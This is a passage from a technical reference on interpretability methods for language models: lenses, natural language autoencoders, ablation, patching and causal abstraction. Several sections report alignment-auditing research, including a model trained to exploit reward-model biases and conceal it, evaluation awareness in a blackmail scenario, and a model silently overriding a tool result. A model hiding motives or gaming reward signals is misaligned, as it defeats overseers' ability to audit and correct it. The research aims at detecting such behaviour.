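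The standard version of the lens uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, though it beat both older lenses with only 10 texts. Computing the lens takes one backward pass per text for each dimension of the stream, or about five million passes for 1,000 texts and a model with 5,120 dimensions. This is done only once, and reading an activation then takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Because there are no random starting weights, the same model and texts always give the same directions, unlike with an SAE.

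Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of prompts in which the model had to compute a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six, beating the logit lens modestly on two and substantially on the other four. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network, but that is not a disadvantage for someone who wants to see the steps before the answer.

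### Noise, abstract content, then the next word

In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they contain abstract content that persists over many tokens, and in the last few layers they switch to what the model is about to output. In one experiment, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readouts included "fruit", "thinking" and "orange" in the middle layers and "edly" in the final ones.

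The order of the readouts can reveal the order of a computation. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the ranking first. The next intermediate result, 42, reached the top about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers.

Noise in the early layers could mean that they contain no such concepts, or that the lens cannot read them. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but a test without the lens supports the boundary at layer 38. They blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As the proportions changed, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other in the early layers, but from about layer 38 it jumped between them at a threshold. Dehaene and Naccache had called for a test with graded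 inputs because their theory of consciousness, the global neuronal workspace, predicts such jumps. They still do not consider all-or-none entry into the workspace fully demonstrated.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors can equal any activation. To get a meaningful decomposition, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors and no negative weights:

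h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25.

The set of all such sums is the J-space. It resembles the output of an SAE whose dictionary comes with labels. Despite the name, it is not a subspace, because the sum of two of its members may need 50 vectors.

In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors at a time improved the reconstruction more than random directions did. Together they explained at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions explained. The lens therefore leaves out most of what a layer contains, including much of the information about syntax.

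The 25 vectors also do not amount to 25 ideas. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that reading out tokens inflates the count, since several words can describe one object or scene. An experiment with word lists supports this. After just the word "shark", the readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the words on a list were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had read so far were present at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

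### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

The lens can also edit activations. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of "spider" and "ant". The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts of the two vectors in h, and the edit exchanges them:

c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c).

If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap, and the part of h at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 before the swap and 6 after it.

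On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer. This is evidence that the swaps don't work only because the vector for "spider" contains some "eight".

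The swaps were less reliable when the same concept was tested on many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the capital, the language and the continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the right answer ranked first only 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the readout, such as small numbers.

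Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, and split this direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part carried only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. The J-space is defined by its influence on the model's words, so it is not very surprising that it controls what the model reports. Its role in unspoken reasoning steps is better evidence that the lens has found something the model uses.

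A word in the readout may be irrelevant to the model's current task. When the model worked with a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the wrong language, and give Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model can also use information that is missing from the readout. It broke lines at about the right width even though no numbers appeared in the readout, while numbers did appear when it was asked how long the line was.

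### Single tokens and open models

The standard lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect, and an abstract concept without a short name may be spread over many tokens or not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues have an extension for phrases, which they expect others to improve. Even a perfect vocabulary would not show how concepts relate. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the spider has eight legs. Some readouts in the middle layers are also uninterpretable, for unknown reasons.

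All the intervention results above come from Claude models, whose weights are not public. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced open code and an online demonstration on open models. A week later, *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeated the spider example on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This agrees with the results for Claude, but it comes from a single prompt, and the article does not include a swap on Gemma.

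### Decoders that answer questions

A language model can also describe an activation in words. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) inserts an activation from one text into a second prompt that asks the model to explain it. This needs no training, but models are not very good at it because they do not normally receive vectors from a middle layer as input.

LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains a decoder model to answer questions about a conversation, given activations from it. In the training conversations, an instruction fixes some property of the assistant's behaviour, for example that it will bring up quantum mechanics. The right answers are based on this instruction. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues named such decoders "activation oracles". They found that oracles answer better if they first learn a simpler task, such as reproducing the text that preceded an activation.

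Oracles let a researcher ask directly about a concept, but the question can suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model believes its user is Russian may guess from the question instead of reading the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks the way it did, one oracle invented an unrelated reason involving memorable brand names. Training an oracle also requires examples with known answers, and nobody knows the right answers for a model's unspoken reasoning.

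### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the need for right answers by testing whether a description is good enough to rebuild the activation. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads the description and produces a vector. Training minimises the average of

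|h − AR(z)|²,

where z is the verbalizer's description of h and AR(z) the vector that the reconstructor makes from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients cannot pass through sampled words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each NLA reads only one layer, which in most of their experiments was two-thirds of the way through the network.

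The loss does not require readable text, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalise the verbalizer for moving far from this starting point. They checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

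*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) emphasises a drawback of the summaries. Their prompt asked Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text, so some of what sounds like a model's inner voice reflects how another model portrays one.

### Fluent and false

One NLA described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that was not in the text. The training objective helps explain such errors because it can reward them. A wrong title from the right dynasty still brings the reconstructed vector closer to the original than no title would. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, the results fit this explanation. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The differences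 were too noisy to be used to judge individual claims. The frequency of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

A reader can check a claim about the text by looking at the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about what the model intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to broad themes than to details, and to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because both kinds were more often true where they could check. They then look for confirmation from a different method. In one transcript, a calculation tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct result, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on it. A separate analysis based on SAE latents showed the same, with an "ends in 91" latent active on the original problem.

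Another check is to edit the description. Opus 4.6 had the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its NLA descriptions at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with the related words, and ran the reconstructor on both versions. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at that token:

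h′ = h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|, where Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original).

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", but the edit succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were strange. A vector for "mouse" might also make that word more likely without involving any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, with no mention of any particular number, made odd answers much more common than a random vector did. However, the behaviour itself was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

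When a model does not state a belief, researchers can at least test whether the descriptions change when the belief should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe activations at 50 random tokens per response, and counted the model as aware of being tested if any description said so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in conversations with real users. Steering Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness raised the rate, and rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. These percentages are useful for comparing conditions but do not measure how often the model believes it is in a test. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it, and missed it even at tokens right next to the statement.

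### An audit for a planted motive

The most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a motive that Marks and colleagues had planted for an earlier study. They had used invented documents to teach it that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. In the test, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and examined its activations. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model biases.

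According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on general text gave the agents a latent for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for the motive behind it.

This is a clear improvement, though the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also helped them. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Access to the training data also affects how much an NLA helps. Agents that could search only the pretraining texts often found the invented documents almost immediately, and an NLA brought them no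 benefit. Agents that could search the data from every stage of training mostly looked in the later stages, which didn't contain the documents, and an NLA raised their success rate. Dubach's conclusion that NLAs give an advantage only when the training data is withheld is therefore too strong.

The method takes a lot of computation, which limits where an auditor can use it. Applying it to every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of description. Training also takes a lot of computation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the internals of models, offers ready-made NLAs for some open models.

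The Jacobian lens takes far less compute, and Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a model with the same planted motive. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the motive, or when the logit lens was applied to the model with the motive. But Gurnee and colleagues knew to look for these two words, and an auditor who didn't might have overlooked them among "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

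## Testing whether the model uses a candidate representation

To test whether a model uses a candidate representation, researchers change that representation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as predicted. The same test applies to candidates from probes, SAEs and verbal descriptions. A representation is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if setting it produces the behaviour. Most interventions test only necessity or only sufficiency, and the cruder ones also change whatever else is encoded in the same activation.

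### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model needs a representation by replacing part of an activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation inserts zero, mean ablation inserts the average over many inputs, and resample ablation inserts the value from another input.

The choice of replacement value can affect the result. Suppose the activation along some direction is 11 for French text and 9 for English text. Setting it to zero removes the information about language, but it also gives later layers a value they never normally receive, and the model may fail for that reason alone. The mean, 10, is safer here. When a model represents the weekdays as points on a circle, however, the mean is the centre, where no day lies. Resampling inserts a value that the model produces, though that value may not fit the rest of the activation.

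An ablation also needs a comparison, because removing anything of the same size might do similar damage. Liu and Deng switched off latents with coherent top tokens, then compared the effect with that of switching off other latents of matching size that were active at the same position. The score of the top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. They ran the test on the text where each latent was most active, so the effect on ordinary text is probably smaller.

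As with amnesic probing, an ablation that has no effect is ambiguous. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) mention earlier findings that other components can compensate for a missing one. They therefore treat a small drop in accuracy after ablating a subspace as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use it.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation,

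h′ = h + αv,

and tests sufficiency. If adding a "French" direction makes a model answer English questions in French, the direction is enough to switch the language. The model may still choose its language by another route when nobody intervenes.

With a large enough α, almost any direction changes the output, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. The value of α should also be realistic. If French and English texts differ by 2 along a direction of length 1, an effect at α = 2 is some evidence about ordinary processing, but much weaker evidence if it appears only at α = 20.

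### Activation patching

Patching avoids having to choose a strength, because the replacement value comes from a second run of the same model. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean run) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted run), and measure the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". One stores an activation from the clean run, inserts it at the same site in the corrupted run, and lets the model finish. The recovered effect is

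(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the difference in scores is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch, the recovered effect is

(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

The patch restored three quarters of the difference between the runs. This ratio can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unreliable when the two runs give nearly the same score.

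One can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. The two versions answer different questions, as becomes clear when two sites both carry the name of the city:

| How the later layers combine the sites | Clean value into corrupted run, one site | Corrupted value into clean run, one site |
|---|---|---|
| Either site is enough | Answer restored | No change |
| Both sites are needed | No change | Answer lost |

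The first version tests whether the site is sufficient when the rest of the run is corrupted, and the second tests whether it is necessary when the rest is intact. Both are needed because the first can miss sites that only work together, and the second can miss redundant sites.

Patching a whole activation is still imprecise. At the last token of the last layer, the recovered effect is always 1, because the next-token prediction depends on nothing else. That doesn't show which part of the activation represents the city. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a natural refinement, which is to replace only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace. For a single direction v of length 1,

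h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v,

where the base is the run being changed and the source is the run that supplies the value. The result has the source's reading along v and is otherwise identical to the base activation.

### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the algorithm a model implements. Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, with a variable for the carry. In this algorithm, 17 + 25 has a carry of 1 and 30 + 47 has a carry of 0. Running the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32 instead of 42. If some part of the activation represents the carry, copying that part from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32.

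The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every such intervention on a variable has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for mechanistic claims. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out its strictest form, in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of network variables. The groups do not overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group.

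Single neurons often don't correspond to single features. In the two-neuron example at the start of this reference, an English question has the activation (−0.71, 0.71) and a French statement has (0.71, 0.71). Copying neuron 1 from the statement into the question makes the question's activation identical to the statement's, so both the language and the sentence type change. After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate represents "French" and the other "question". Swapping only the "French" coordinate changes the language and gives a French question.

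Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the rotation from examples:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a site in the model, and a number k of coordinates.
2. Run the model on a base and a source input, and multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R, which is random at first.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the model finish.
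4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The loss is the average of −log p(y*), where y* is the algorithm's answer after the swap. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new input pairs for which the model and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

DAS needs more than labels for a concept, because someone has to specify what should happen to the output when the concept changes.

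### Changing a city's country without changing its language

RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, scores disentanglement using questions about cities, such as which country a city is in or which language people speak there. If one copies the "country" part of the activation for Tokyo in place of the same part for Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included part of RAVEL in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In half of their tests, the question is about the swapped attribute and the answer should change, while in the other half it is about a different attribute and the answer should stay the same. Swapping the whole activation therefore passes about half of the tests, as does changing nothing. A score of 75% is only halfway between this 50% baseline and a perfect score.

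The benchmark also includes the carry in addition and, for multiple-choice questions, the position of the right answer in the list. The source question labels its options with different letters from the base question, which separates this position from the answer letter. If the right answer is fourth in the source, swapping in its position should produce the letter of the base question's fourth option, while swapping in its letter should produce the source's letter.

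Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that learn only which existing units to swap: neurons (here, the raw coordinates of the activation), principal components or SAE latents. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which one team extended DAS in two ways. One version passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, and the other also adds a small MLP during training. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

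| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Selected principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
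| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | – | 53 (65) |
| DAS with an MLP | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | 81 (94) | – |

DAS did best among the original methods, which is not very surprising, since only it could build new directions to fit the hypothesised algorithm. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is fairer because the same procedure selected both. Neurons did better on every variable in the table. This agrees with the earlier finding that SAEs help little when someone already knows which concept to look for.

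Even the extended versions only partly separate a city's country from its other attributes. The simpler version does about as well as the one with an MLP, so the improvement does not seem to depend on a very flexible map. Arad and colleagues still want more controls to show that such methods find variables in the model rather than learn them on their own.

None of the methods found convincing evidence that the models represent the carry. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models may not represent it, or may represent it nonlinearly. Later attempts to find it with more flexible maps show that a successful swap can be misleading.

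### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can change the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is 0 for both, but a positive value would make the model answer "Paris" and a negative value would make it answer "Rome". The pathway through the second coordinate is normally dormant, and the model gets its answer from somewhere else.

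Next, we patch along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). The two landmarks have different readings along v because their first coordinates differ. Giving the Colosseum the Eiffel Tower's reading also changes its second coordinate from 0 to 1, and the model answers "Paris". The patch has combined a first coordinate that has no effect on the answer with a second that contains no information about the city, yet the result makes v look like a representation of the city.

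In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom (including Geiger) had developed DAS, argued that a patch does not necessarily fail as a test when part of its direction lies where later layers don't read. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, they meant that a genuine representation may also lie partly in such a direction. The table adds a genuine case to the example, in which both coordinates vary with the city and later layers still read only the second.

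| | Dormant pathway | Genuine representation |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Colosseum | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Colosseum, patched along v | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Colosseum, patched in the second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |

In both cases, half of v lies in the direction that later layers ignore, and patching along v gives "Paris". The reply is therefore right that this overlap proves nothing by itself. But if one patches only the coordinate that later layers read, the genuine patch still works and the illusory one has no effect, because that coordinate is the same for both landmarks. Patching along v also produces different activations in the two cases. The illusory patch gives (0, 1), which neither landmark would produce, while the genuine one reproduces the Eiffel Tower's activation exactly.

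In a real model, it is harder to separate the parts of an activation that affect later layers from the parts that don't, because the later layers are numerous and nonlinear. One can still check whether the patched activations resemble natural ones and whether the effect persists when the parts of the subspace are patched separately.

### Any algorithm in any network

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map between activations and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves that task. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations at each layer, that every possible output has some activation at each layer that produces it, and that some technical conditions hold.

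A sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. If every input produces a distinct activation, the map can identify the two inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network give this answer. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond preserving its input.

Their experiments show that this is possible in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second clause repeats the order of the names or reverses it. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights. It was also high in the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which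 never learned the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

Restricting the map makes the test somewhat informative again. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and during training their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. But the restriction helps only if researchers choose it before seeing which map scores best and have a reason to think the model represents variables this way. Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify their intuition that the linear maps described the model better. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

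The restriction to linear maps seems to exclude little so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly. The circle of weekdays is consistent with this, because a linear map is enough to swap the whole plane that contains the circle. But small recurrent networks do represent some causal variables nonlinearly, so finding a case in a language model would not be shocking.

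Another remedy is to test the map on inputs that differ systematically from those used to fit it. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low. A real variable for the order of the names should not depend on which names they are, but a map that only memorises what to do with "Juana" fails on new names. Another useful check is to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights, much as control tasks do for probes.

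### Reading one concept and writing another

A linear map can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in November 2026. They trained one to implement an absurd grammar rule in Pythia-1B, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "The woman next to the counter" would be followed by "are". The model doesn't follow this rule, but under the trained map, swapping one coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs more likely.

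The algebra of the swap explains how. If L is an invertible linear map, w its first row and d the first column of its inverse, then swapping the first coordinate gives

h′ = h_base + (w·(h_source − h_base)) d, with w·d = 1.

For a rotation, w and d are the same vector, so the map reads and writes along one direction, but for other linear maps they can differ. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the second determines whether the verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). Both sentences have a singular subject, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Let w = (1, 0.5) and d = (0, 2). The readings of the two sentences differ by 2 because of gender, so the swap adds 2 × (0, 2) to the activation for "man". The result, (−1, 3), gives a plural verb because the map connects two directions that the model keeps separate.

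Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. Unlike in the dormant pathway, the model may normally use both directions, but for other purposes. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if one direction separates the inputs into tight enough clusters, another steers the output, and the inputs do not lie too close to the steering threshold. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

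The same method also seemed to find the missing carry, a less obviously implausible result than the grammar rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues applied a rotation, then a general linear map to only two of the rotated coordinates. Swapping one of these two changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicted, more reliably than with a rotation alone. A researcher looking only at this score would have concluded that the model represented the carry after all.

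Changing the two-dimensional subspace at layer 20 is sufficient to control the model's answer to an addition problem, but two further tests suggest that the model hardly needs the subspace to produce the answer. Deleting it reduced accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes instead left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points, so the subspace may matter slightly.

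For the second test, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the perpendicular one. The natural activations all lay in a region where the output stayed the same. When they repeated the test for real subject-verb agreement, activations from singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

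They also found that the direction separating sums with and without a carry could be connected to changing the answer by amounts other than 10. This suggests a simple control for any swap, which is to fit the same kind of map to a similar but implausible algorithm. If that map works equally well, the plausible algorithm's success is weak evidence that the model uses it.

### Activations outside the usual range

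Ablation and patching can both produce activations that the model would never produce by itself, even if each inserted value is natural. In patching, the replaced coordinate may be normal for the source input and the rest of the activation normal for the base input, but the combination may be abnormal. Sutter and colleagues describe work by Grant and colleagues that distinguishes harmless departures from natural activations, such as changes in a direction that later layers ignore, from departures that activate hidden pathways. The dormant pathway is an extreme case of the second kind.

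Steering has the same problem when a concept lies on a curve. If the weekdays form a regular circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are. No day lies there, and it is unclear what the model should do with an activation there.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, propose to follow the curve instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activations at layer 28. After reducing these to 64 dimensions, they averaged all activations that shared a correct answer and fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u is the position along the curve. The two ways of steering from h₀ to h₁ are then

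straight line: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

along the curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁),

with t running from 0 to 1. At each of 50 points, they replaced the model's activation with the point on the path.

Along the curve, the model's preferred answer moved from one day to the next in order. Along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's normal output probabilities and calculated how far the steered outputs were from it. The distance between two distributions p and q was

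−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …),

which is zero if they are identical.

They then reversed the experiment. They took a series of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce them, without using the curve in activation space. The last two columns show how closely the resulting paths and the straight lines match that curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Concept | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, curve | Match of straight line | Match of path found from outputs |
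|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Steering along the curve reduced the distance from natural outputs by a factor of 2.8 on average. The reverse search is stronger evidence that the model uses the curve's shape, although the match for ages was modest and the search was limited to 32 of the dimensions used to fit the curve.

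The method also works on two-dimensional surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model a long random walk over a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, from which it had to learn which words were neighbours. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface moved the predicted position horizontally and left the vertical position nearly unchanged, and steering along the other did the reverse. The coordinates are disentangled in the sense that each can be controlled separately, but they curve through activation space.

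Steering along the curve and ordinary linear steering start and end at the same natural activations, so the curve's advantage is in the intermediate steps. How much that matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to change Monday into Thursday could insert Thursday's average activation directly. The advantage also depends on the curvature. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found in synthetic data that nonlinear steering outperformed linear steering when the curvature was high.

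All the concepts in the language-model tests have values that people can list and arrange in advance, and the model's answer is one of those values. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested the method on refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where nobody knows the shape beforehand, or on intermediate steps of a computation. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) partly addresses this limitation by learning the surface from unlabeled data.

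Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that their approach could also help against unrestricted maps. Fitting a curve or surface to natural activations first, and allowing swaps only along its coordinates, gives the map much less freedom to implement the algorithm by itself. This should rule out many artificial solutions, including those that depend on a dormant pathway, but not necessarily parasite features. As Sutter and colleagues point out, the direction that steers the output may be active on other inputs, so a swap can produce an activation that does occur in the model, but never on the inputs in question.

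## Narrowing the search in a very large network

A researcher has to choose a site before probing or patching it, and a large model has too many sites to try them all. Take a model with 100 layers and an input of 1,000 tokens. Its residual stream alone has 100,000 sites, and patching each of them separately for 200 pairs of prompts takes

100 × 1,000 × 200 = 20 million

forward passes, or complete runs of the model. Smaller components are far more numerous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022.

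Storage is the other limit. An activation of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes 16 kilobytes, so a billion of them, a common amount for training an SAE, take about 16 terabytes per layer. A difference of means needs almost no storage, because each activation can be discarded after it is added to a running total. The totals for two classes at one token position, across all 100 layers, fit in 7 megabytes.

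### From coarse to fine

The first step that takes the least compute is to train a simple probe on each layer's activations. One forward pass produces the activations at every layer, so 200 pairs of texts require only 400 passes. If there are no labels, a lens can replace the probes. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a concept often remains readable many layers after the last one that uses it. High accuracy at layer 60 is therefore weak evidence that layer 60 matters. The layer where accuracy first rises is more informative, because the model must have computed the concept near there or moved it there from another token.

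The second step is to patch large pieces. Replacing the residual stream at every position of a layer tells us nothing, since the rest of the run then simply repeats the run that supplied the values. One has to patch some positions and leave the others alone. In the example, we could divide the 1,000 tokens into 20 segments of 50 and patch each segment at every tenth layer:

| Stage | Patches per pair | Pairs | Forward passes |
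|---|---|---|---|
| 20 segments at 10 layers | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
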